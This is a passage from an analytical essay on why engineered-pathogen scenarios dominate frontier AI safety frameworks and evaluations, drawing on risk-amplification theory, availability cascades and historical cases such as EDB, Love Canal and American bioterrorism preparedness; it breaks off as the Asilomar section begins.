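# Why engineered pathogens became the central catastrophe in AI safety testing, and what the focus does to other threats

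## The engineered-pathogen scenario and the tests and policies built around it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model comes too close to one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies differ considerably in length and ambition, but the engineered-pathogen scenario recurs across them. In this scenario, someone uses AI help to make or alter a pathogen and causes a pandemic or another outbreak with mass casualties. Explaining why companies and governments settled on this scenario, and whether other dangers get less attention as a result, requires history and sociology more than biology.

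Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by staff at the company that develops the Claude models, reviewed the policies in METR's collection as of July 2025 and found "some reference to biorisk" in every one. The post calls this "striking", and it is, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are generalists. They learn from financial models and fan fiction as well as from scientific papers, and nothing in their design makes pathogens a more obvious concern than, say, bank fraud. The post defends the priority, mainly by citing the severity of an attack that spreads, but grants that a company could have put numerous other security threats first.

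### The chain from intent to release

In its simplest form, the scenario has five requirements. A person or group must want to cause mass harm (intent), learn what to make and how (information), obtain equipment and supplies (materials), make the pathogen (laboratory work) and expose people to it (release). The attack fails if any one requirement is not met, so AI changes the outcome only where it helps an attacker meet a requirement they would otherwise have failed to meet.

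The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the chance of passing the first link, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. How much AI help with information can raise that chance therefore depends on how often attackers already get past the information link. If attackers with an internet connection already get past it nine times in ten, perfect help raises the overall chance by a ninth at most, provided the other links stay the same. If they get past it one time in a hundred, the same help could multiply the overall chance a hundredfold. Much of the dispute about AI and biology is over which of these cases is closer to the truth, and whether information was ever the real obstacle.

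Most claims about how AI could help someone make a pathogen concern access to information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, notes that the relevant information is already on the internet, but that AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster. Another claim is that AI could help with laboratory work. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down, and a model that can troubleshoot a failed procedure might supply some of it. Anthropic attributes much of the easier access to materials to cheaper supplies and standard equipment, a change that has little to do with chatbots.

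The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, divides the same process into finer stages for testing: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify (trying to widen the attack's social effects). The list does not include intent. Evaluators assume a willing attacker and ask what that attacker could do with a model, so even perfect tests would not measure how many such people exist.

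A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. The engineered-pathogen scenario contains at least two. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who produce a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The two require different tests because a model might greatly help a beginner but not a specialist, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe the debate over which group gains more as unresolved.

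### From a test result to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three main methods. In a benchmark, testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and probe the model, changing their approach as they go. A controlled study compares people who have access to the model with people who do not.

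Controlled studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with existing tools such as the internet. Anthropic ran several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures. The trials tested only written plans, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies for real attempts. Laws and treaties limit how realistic the studies can be. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks for laboratory work because a realistic study of weapons development might itself be illegal.

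Uplift also depends on what the tester compares the model with, and companies use different baselines. In the policies that METR excerpts, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. None of these choices is obviously wrong, but they measure different things. Uplift will tend to grow with every generation of models if the baseline is fixed in the past, but the same models may appear to add almost nothing when compared with whatever is freely available today, which now includes other companies' AI.

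A frontier safety framework is the policy that gives such results their consequences: a developer's published account of which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre for AI governance; lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer reports its safety test results in a system card, which it publishes together with the model. (Anthropic now also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the risk from its models as a group and are not tied to a release.)

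In an invented example, a company called Northlake is about to release a model. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly help" a person with a science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Northlake first tests the model on written questions about laboratory problems. The model scores 78 per cent, while specialists average 60. The model therefore has a great deal of relevant knowledge, but the score does not measure whether a beginner could use it. To test that, the company recruits sixty science graduates to plan a harmless project of similar difficulty. All of them have the internet, and half also have the model. Graders who do not know who had the model give the plans an average of 55 points out of 100 for the group with the model and 35 for the group without it.

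The uplift is 20 points, and the framework has no rule for whether that counts as "significant" help. Most of the assisted plans still contain a mistake that would have stopped the project. Northlake's safety team reports that it can neither show nor rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The chief executive decides to treat the threshold as reached. Engineers add classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous biology. They also add monitoring for misuse, an exemption procedure for vetted researchers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. Northlake then releases the model with a system card that contains the trial results and the reasons for the decision.

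Real safeguards follow this outline fairly closely. Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer plan in the public log of changes to its policy: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response when users find a way around the rest. Developers have also faced the awkward decision in the middle of the outline. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Bengio and colleagues describe similar precautions that year at OpenAI, which acted without definitive evidence, and at Google DeepMind, where a model had set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. In practice, then, failure to prove a model safe has been enough for a developer to act on a threshold, even without proof of danger.

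### The rival threats

Other threats also warrant the same testers' attention. The nearest rival for it is hacking, in which a model finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, or enables a less skilled person to do so. Chemical weapons are usually grouped with biological ones as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, although Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid chemical weapons less attention. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Manipulation is the use of AI to shift the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, for instance before an election. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain power over a government, an army or an economy that it could not have gained with human help alone.

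The policies cover these threats unevenly. According to METR's list of threat models in the twelve frameworks, six developers include automated AI research, which could speed up AI progress beyond what people can oversee. Two include loss of control, and two more include something close to it, such as a model that copies itself and keeps itself running. Two include manipulation, and none lists concentration of power by that name, though Anthropic has since mentioned rapid disruptions to the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research.

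### Shared, dominant, crowding out

Critics and defenders of the focus on pathogens often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that everyone includes the scenario. The second is that it gets the largest share of effort. The third is that it leaves other threats with less attention or effort than they would otherwise get.

METR lists biological or CBRN risk among the threat models of eleven out of twelve frameworks. The exception is the framework of Cohere (2025), a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's framework still counts towards the unanimity that Anthropic reported, because that finding required only "some reference" to biorisk, and Cohere mentions biorisk in order to object to its priority. Cohere argues that existing research neglects "entire risk chains beyond access to information" and does not systematically compare language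 models with the internet. The second complaint was overstated, since the research organisation RAND and OpenAI had each run such a comparison by early 2024. Cohere directs its own assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", including discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

The other eleven do not all describe the same event either. Magic, a developer of coding models, describes the full scenario, in which a non-expert makes a viable pandemic agent. Naver, a South Korean company, mentions biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. Several others use the broad CBRN heading, which includes weapons that cannot spread from person to person. Nearly all developers therefore share a category, but fewer specify a pandemic. Hacking in some form also appears in eleven of the twelve entries on METR's list, if one counts Cohere's concern with malware and an entry for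 which Anthropic had not yet set a threshold, so counting mentions does not show what sets pathogens apart.

To test whether engineered pathogens dominate AI safety work, one would need to compare the effort spent on each threat on a common scale, such as tests run, staff hours, money or safeguards built. A ranking by money could differ from a ranking by number of tests, since a trial with human volunteers costs far more than an automated benchmark. Developers' safety frameworks are a poor guide to this effort. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, found the commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will decide or establish whether it kept its word. A developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 per cent on the assessment's scale, three times the current median. There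 are hints of dominance at individual companies. Anthropic describes biological weapons as "a major initial focus" of its evaluations and safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and two of the four thresholds in its 2026 policy concern chemical or biological weapons. But the company also reports considerable investment in research on hacking, and the number of thresholds doesn't measure effort, because one threshold may require a single test and another a hundred.

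Crowding out is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe how much attention other threats would have received without the focus on pathogens. Dominance is not enough to prove it, since alarm about pathogens may have brought in money and staff that no other threat would have attracted. In that case the other threats lost nothing, and they may even have gained from methods that biologists worked out first. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has written that it is looking for critical steps in cyberattacks "similar to those we have identified for chemical and biological weapons". Pathogens can also crowd out another threat without becoming dominant. If a team that works mostly on hacking replaces its two specialists in manipulation with two biologists, work on manipulation has lost staff to pathogens, although hacking still gets the most effort.

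Showing that the pathogen scenario crowded out work on other threats would therefore require records of effort over time, ideally from developers that took up the scenario at different dates or with different intensity. It would also require a way to tell whether total effort was fixed or growing. The most direct evidence would be a planning document showing which test a company dropped to make room for a biological one.

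## How warnings about a risk grow stronger or weaker as they spread

Most people who act on a warning about a catastrophe have not studied the danger themselves. They heard the warning from someone else, who may also have heard it second-hand, and warnings tend to change as they spread. Researchers who study chemical, nuclear and environmental hazards have two well-known accounts of how this happens. The social amplification framework describes a warning's path from the first report to its effects on markets and laws. The theory of availability cascades explains how a belief can gain credibility because people keep repeating it.

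### From a risk event to its ripples

Some hazards that technical experts rate as minor greatly alarm the public, while some that they rate as serious cause little alarm. To explain this mismatch, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows the idea from communications theory that everyone who passes on a message also alters it, strengthening some parts and weakening others.

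The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a discovery of pollution, or a report of exposure to something harmful. Pieces of information about the risk, called signals, then reach "amplification stations". These include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. A message can change when a station receives it and again when the station passes it on.

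Kasperson and colleagues propose that a warning goes through seven steps at each station. In an invented example, a laboratory finds traces of a solvent in a town's wells. A local reporter reads only the summary of the laboratory's report (filtering) and takes "detectable" to mean "dangerous" (decoding). The reporter remembers a poisoning in another town and judges the danger by it (processing with a mental shortcut). Because children drink the water, the reporter thinks the council ought to act (attaching values). Colleagues in the newsroom agree (checking with peers). The reporter decides to press for new wells (forming an intention) and publishes a story (acting). Readers then go through the same steps, starting from an article that leaves out the solvent's concentration and the legal limit.

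Four features of the information affect how much a warning grows: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words call to mind. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. People also tend to believe a factual statement more after hearing it several times, especially from different sources. A prestigious source can make up for thin content, at least for a while.

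Public concern also depends on what people think an event reveals about a technology. A train crash that kills many people may have little wider effect, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more concern if people take it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the technology.

People then change their behaviour, and those changes have further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all makers, then fell by more than a quarter. These effects can also increase the physical danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators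 around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

Most of these stories begin with an accident, but nobody has traced an outbreak to AI help. The framework can still apply to the engineered-pathogen scenario because reports and discoveries also count as risk events, and the AI events that drew attention to the scenario in 2022 and 2023 were reports and discoveries.

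### Attenuation

Warnings can also weaken as they spread, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic contaminants of peanut butter. The public showed little interest in these risks, although all were well documented. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with daily life while attending to every risk, but it can also delay protection. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), describes research on the American opioid crisis, in which muted responses to growing signs of harm before 2011 allowed the problem to become a national emergency.

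Experiments have reproduced some of this on a small scale. In one described in the same review, messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read six articles with differing views of the chemical triclosan, then had 17 minutes to write a message about it to another participant. Stress weakened the warning, so we can't assume that anxious people always pass on more alarm than they receive.

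Amplifying warnings about one risk may weaken warnings about others. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. They believe they are the first to show this with data. The finding is the closest this literature comes to showing that one risk crowds out others, but it may not apply to AI safety testing, whose budget may be less fixed than the space in a newspaper.

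### How concern about food narrowed the assessment of EDB

A warning can weaken before the public hears anything, as happened with ethylene dibromide (EDB). American farmers and millers used this chemical to kill pests in soil, fruit and stored grain. Far more of it went into leaded petrol, where it kept lead deposits from building up in engines. According to *Ethylene Dibromide* (Simpson, 1984), a report for the US Congress, about 230 million pounds a year went into petrol and about 20 million into pesticides.

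By 1973 several studies had reported that EDB caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed ending many of its agricultural uses in 1980, but did not make a final decision until September 1983, after EDB had turned up in groundwater. Florida started testing food that month. By 20 December it had banned the sale of grain products with more than one part per billion of EDB, the smallest amount the tests could detect, and muffin mixes and grits disappeared from its shops. In February 1984 the EPA suspended the use of EDB on grain and recommended a limit of 30 parts per billion in ready-to-eat food, while Massachusetts set its own limit at one part per billion. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, had already complained of a national quest for the "chemical of the month", according to Time's *The EPA announces and proposes but is haunted by the past*.

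These measures dealt with farms, food and water. The EPA set no standard for exposure from petrol. Kasperson and colleagues write that intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater led the agency to concentrate on those two routes, although it was well aware that petrol emissions were a significant source of exposure. The risk assessment itself was therefore the first step that filtered the warning. Politicians, journalists and the public heard from the start about cancer from food and water, and nothing about exposure through the air.

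The omission looks large given the estimates of a panel that advised New Jersey on EDB. A panel member's account, *Pulling EDB-contaminated foods off supermarket shelves* (Greenberg, 2011), gives the panel's figures for extra lifetime cancer risk per million people. EDB in ordinary outdoor air added 80. Grain and citrus foods added 190 if they contained EDB at the EPA's limit, but only 6 at the Massachusetts limit. Much of the food was well below the EPA's limit, and 20 of the 23 commercial breads in the panel's survey had no detectable EDB. Some citrus fruit contained far more, but many shoppers probably got more of their EDB risk from air than from food, even at the height of the scare.

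Simpson reports that the EPA called exposure from petrol insignificant compared with exposure from agriculture, which casts doubt on the claim that the agency knew better. It may have believed its own statement. New York State did not, and its assessment, which included outdoor air, found a significantly greater risk than the EPA's. The absolute risk estimates are also uncertain because they are extrapolated from animals that received enormous doses. Greenberg says they could be off by a factor of ten thousand or more, and the Cato Institute's *EDB and the Marigold Option* attacked the EPA for assuming that cancer risk rises in a straight line across a 250,000-fold range of doses. The comparison between food and air is somewhat more reliable than either estimate alone, since much of the error would affect both. But scientists in 1984 knew little about whether EDB does more harm when inhaled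 or when swallowed.

People had some reason to distrust the EPA, and their distrust made the alarm worse. Powell (1996) notes in *The 1983-84 Suspensions of EDB Under FIFRA and the 1989 Asbestos Ban* that a senior EPA official had earlier doctored scientific data to justify lighter regulation. When data from outside the agency set off the scare, the EPA had no credibility left to describe the risk. The effects went beyond the grocery trade, because methyl bromide, the first replacement for EDB as a fumigant, turned out to damage the ozone layer. EDB itself remained an additive in leaded petrol for American road vehicles until the EPA finished phasing out that fuel in 1996.

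An AI developer makes a choice like the EPA's when it selects which threat models to test. If it tests for help with pathogens but not for manipulation, its system card will contain results only on pathogens. Journalists and lawmakers who read the card will learn more about a danger they already knew of and nothing about manipulation.

### Availability cascades and Love Canal

The social amplification framework lists many influences on a warning without specifying how they combine. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, offer a more definite mechanism based on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and more people talk about it.

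People join a cascade for informational or reputational reasons. Some have little evidence of their own and treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others want approval or fear disapproval, so they endorse what seems to be the accepted view, whatever they privately think. These motives reinforce each other because listeners cannot easily tell the two groups apart, so someone who agrees only to avoid a quarrel looks like one more person with evidence. A cascade may spread through a single profession or a core of activists without affecting anyone else.

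Some people try to start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say they can be found anywhere in society, including government, business and charities. Their motives may be selfish or altruistic, and their campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems.

The article's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and tests then found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, though the EPA judged the water safe to drink. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived in the area, read frightening newspaper stories about the canal. She organised a petition,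 went from door to door, led the homeowners' association and eventually appeared on national television. The group once decided to take two coffins to the state capitol, which Gibbs described as a way of staying in the news.

In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, President Carter did the same within days, and the state agreed to pay for 239 families to move. In 1980 a study found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before peer review, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. Scientists later discredited the study, but people had a reputational motive not to question such data, because anyone who did risked being treated as an accomplice in a cover-up. A panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but this had no appreciable effect. Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress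 passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone. This doesn't prove it was harmless, and they chose the case to illustrate costly errors. The EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity began, so the policy did not originate with the cascade. The cascade's clearest effect was on priorities. In a 1987 study, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above indoor air pollution, which includes radon.

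### Why ten agreeing experts may count as two

Economists published formal models of informational cascades in the early 1990s, and a small version can be worked out with arithmetic. Ten experts say in turn whether a danger is real. Before anyone sees evidence, the danger is as likely to be real as not. Each expert privately examines one piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them, and then gives the answer that seems more likely. If both answers seem equally likely, the expert follows their own evidence.

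The first expert has only their own evidence, so they report what it shows. Suppose their verdict is "real". If the second expert's evidence agrees, they also say "real". If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second expert follows the tie rule and says "not real". In both cases the others can work out what the second expert saw.

Suppose the first two experts both say "real". Each piece of supporting evidence doubles the odds, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 4/5. If the third expert's evidence points the other way, the odds halve to 2 to 1. That still favours "real", so the third expert says "real" too. The third expert would have said the same with supporting evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from the third's verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third was, and so is every later expert.

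An outsider who treated the ten verdicts as independent would double the odds ten times and arrive at 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because the ten agreeing experts provide only as much evidence as two. The first two experts are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split, the next two start afresh, so four correct cascades form for every wrong one.

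A cascade of a hundred experts would be wrong as often as a smaller one, whereas a hundred experts who pooled their evidence and went with the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. No one in the cascade has been foolish, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that following others is rational for someone who knows little. Real experts do exchange reasons as well as verdicts, and the more they do so, the smaller the problem becomes.

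A purely informational cascade should also be fragile. The public odds never rise above 4 to 1, so one later expert with evidence known to be right nine times in ten would have good reason to disagree, and others would have good reason to follow. In practice, corrections often have less effect. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited three publications exposing scientific myths, and found that 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 argued against it. Reputation may explain some of this, but careless reading may too.

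### Amplified relative to what?

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is no "true" risk which society then distorts, because social responses help determine what the risk is. Yet calling a risk amplified suggests that it has a proper size. They also set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern, which requires using the experts' judgement as a baseline.

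Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised the difficulty in the same year. *It was like the Titanic*, an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, goes further. It argues that the framework has no scale for measuring how much concern is too much, so calling a risk "amplified" in practice discredits those who worry about it. The essay also argues that "amplified" can mean either "louder" or "riskier". More publicity makes a risk louder, but attenuation can make it riskier, because a risk can become more dangerous when it is neglected.

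Defenders have conceded some of the criticism. By 2022, Kasperson and colleagues were calling their work a conceptual framework and "not a theory", and they reported a proposal to drop the expert baseline and study how groups judge one another's reactions. Bryce and colleagues use a relative standard, comparing coverage of an event with other risk news in the same category. This can show that an event stood out, but not whether it deserved the attention.

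The objection is especially hard to answer for engineered pathogens. With EDB, one could at least measure the chemical in bread and air. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic, and many of the people giving the warning are the experts whose judgement would serve as the baseline. A more modest comparison, between a claim and its source, is still possible. If a study finds that a model helped volunteers write better plans, and a later report cites it as proof that the model can help build a weapon, the claim has become stronger, whatever the true risk is.

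In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two popular figures through some 3,700 documents. The figures were that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and that it takes 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents that others cited for these numbers contained original data, and 60 to 80 per cent of citation paths led to no data. A hedged statement became an unhedged one along 9 per cent of paths, and the reverse happened along about 8 per cent, so copying weakened claims almost as often as it strengthened them.

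### How to tell a cascade from independent agreement

Experts may also agree because each has examined the danger and reached the same correct view. The two kinds of agreement look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires looking at how the agreement formed.

The most useful evidence of whether experts reached a view independently would be dated judgements they wrote down before hearing one another's. Failing that, a researcher can follow the citations, as Puy and colleagues did. Citations in independent work should lead back to many separate sets of data, while those in a cascade should lead back to a few early documents or to none. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of copying, since people who work separately seldom make the same slip or cite the same report for a number it does not contain. How often critics are cited is another clue. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy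 for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, found that studies of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations.

Anonymous surveys can help to detect the reputational motive, because people who conform in public may answer differently in private. The surveys would have to cover evidence as well as conclusions, because some people follow the majority sincerely. In the example of the ten experts, those who follow the first two sincerely believe the majority view, so a secret ballot would be as unanimous as the public one. Asked what they had found, on average a third of the followers would report contrary evidence if the shared view were right, and two thirds if it were wrong.

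Some agreement fits neither description. If ten experts agree because they have all read the same excellent study, their agreement is only as strong evidence as the study itself. A belief that spread by copying may still be true. When Puy and colleagues recalculated irrigation's share of water withdrawals from the available data, they got a range of 45 to 90 per cent, which comfortably includes the widely repeated figure of 70 per cent.

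The same caution applies to the eleven of twelve frameworks that list biological or CBRN risk. They would be eleven separate judgements only if each developer had weighed its own evidence before reading the others' policies.

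## Earlier cases in which experts settled on one catastrophe

Experts had settled on a single catastrophe several times before chatbots became a concern. Four episodes are old enough that later events can help us judge whether the agreement was sound: American preparation for bioterrorism, the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, the fear that nanotechnology would produce "grey goo", and the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. They differ in who agreed, what evidence they relied on, what they left out, how much they spent, and how things turned out.

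### Bioterrorism

The American alarm about bioterrorism began with real discoveries, listed in the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), the most detailed critique of that alarm. Between 1989 and 1992 it came out that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had ratified. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had also run a programme. The same year investigators learned that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had spent four years trying and failing to produce biological weapons. The capable programmes in evidence were all run by states, and the main evidence about terrorists was of a failed attempt.

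Fiction helped spread the fear to the top of the government. In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a lone scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Newspapers reported the following year that President Clinton had read it and asked officials whether such an attack was possible. In April 1998 Clinton discussed the danger with a group of scientists at the White House, and by June the administration had asked Congress for nearly $300 million more for defence against chemical and biological weapons. It is hard to say how much of this the novel caused, since the Soviet and Iraqi discoveries were still recent.

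In June 2001 four organisations, among them a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, held a two-day exercise for senior figures called Dark Winter. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. In the scenario, smallpox broke out in Oklahoma City and spread within thirteen days to 25 states and 15 other countries, according to the organisers' account, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, a paper by the exercise's designers (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002), describes the aim as examining the challenges that policymakers would face in such an attack. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of emergency planning in global health, advocates of biodefence also used the exercise to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was "difficult if not impossible to assess". Nunn, at least, was convinced, and told Congress a month later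 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". He may well have been right, but because Dark Winter started with an outbreak, it could only show how a government might cope with one and provided no evidence about whether terrorists could cause it.

That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress then appropriated almost $30 billion for biodefence within four years. Douglas Lovelace, who ran the US Army institute that published Leitenberg's study, wrote in the foreword that Congress did so "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis".

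By then prominent people were treating the matter as settled. In 2003 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, recommended that the government plan for four kinds of biological attack. He called the dangers real and possibly imminent, and wrote that "virtually all experts and policymakers agree with this." In 2005 Bill Frist, the majority leader of the Senate, called the biological threat the greatest existential threat in the world and said an attack within ten years was "inevitable". He wanted a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project", according to an Issues in Science and Technology review of an earlier book by Leitenberg.

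Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, thought that much of this agreement rested on errors. Frist had told an audience at Harvard that the Soviet Union stockpiled 5,000 tons of one agent every year. The only source for the size of that stockpile had never put it above 200 tons in total. Five thousand tons was roughly what all the Soviet wartime factories could have made in a year if they had all been running. Leitenberg also objected to the word "bioterrorism", because once officials used it for the whole subject, they found it easy to credit small groups with abilities that only states had shown.

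The exercises had similar faults. In Dark Winter each infected person gave smallpox to ten others, although Leitenberg put the historical average at three. At the higher rate, one case leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at the lower rate, so the players had little chance of containing the outbreak whatever they did. The designers thought a lower rate would have been irresponsibly optimistic, because few Americans still had immunity and doctors would have been slow to recognise the disease. A later exercise, Atlantic Storm, gave a splinter group of al-Qaida several trained scientists and a veteran of the Soviet programme. The real al-Qaida had one man with a bachelor's degree in biology, who was arrested in December 2001.

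Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, found a related fault among intelligence analysts. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argued that analysts tracked equipment and published science, which are easy to see, and paid too little attention to the working conditions and tacit knowledge that weapons programmes had depended on.

The consensus on bioterrorism left out other serious threats. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS were killing about five million people a year, and ordinary influenza killed 36,000 Americans in an average year. In 2004 a group convened by the CIA and RAND listed ten future threats to American security and did not include terrorists using biological weapons. Over ten days in April 2005, Leitenberg counted five other dangers that someone had called the gravest facing nations, from nuclear terrorism to an asteroid impact. Even Anthony Fauci,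 the government's leading infectious disease official, who had made bioterrorism a main concern, conceded in February 2005 that pandemic influenza was the greater threat. Death tolls alone are not a fair test, since a catastrophe that has never happened has killed no one, but they do show the scale of the ongoing harm that $30 billion might have reduced.

Leitenberg's study describes how security advisers told the director of the World Trade Center that the coming threat was chemical or biological. The director bought protective suits and training for the staff, but the attackers used airliners. Although nobody can say that other precautions would have saved lives, the case shows that a shared expectation can direct preparations towards the wrong attack.

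Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, made a serious case for the spending to Congress in 2005. He argued that defences take years to build, so the terrorists of the time mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" bring weapons within reach of people who wanted them. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is longer than several years. The ten years in Frist's prediction passed without a mass-casualty attack, which is evidence against the prediction but only weak evidence against the concern behind it. If an attack had a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one.

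The anthrax letters do not fit either side's account well. They proved that one person could make a lethal preparation, but the FBI later concluded that this person was Bruce Ivins, a specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the only deadly attack of the period came from inside the biodefence programme that later funding enlarged, so it was poor evidence of what outsiders could do. Leitenberg had warned in 2005 that nobody should draw lessons about terrorist groups from the letters until investigators had found the sender and ruled out a link to that programme.

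The focus eventually widened. President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza in November 2005, and the next year Congress passed a law covering both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Even so, the Simons Center's *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) reports that reviewers of the American response to the 2014–2016 Ebola crisis concluded that the country still had not learned the lessons of Dark Winter. That verdict supports both camps, because the exercise had found a real weakness and billions of dollars had not fixed it. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes Leitenberg's charge that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat. The evidence does not show that they did so deliberately, since people who sincerely feared an attack could have made all of these mistakes.

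### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a harmless laboratory microbe might acquire genes that let it make a toxin, resist antibiotics or cause cancer, and then escape. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments. They did, and in February 1975 the leading researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

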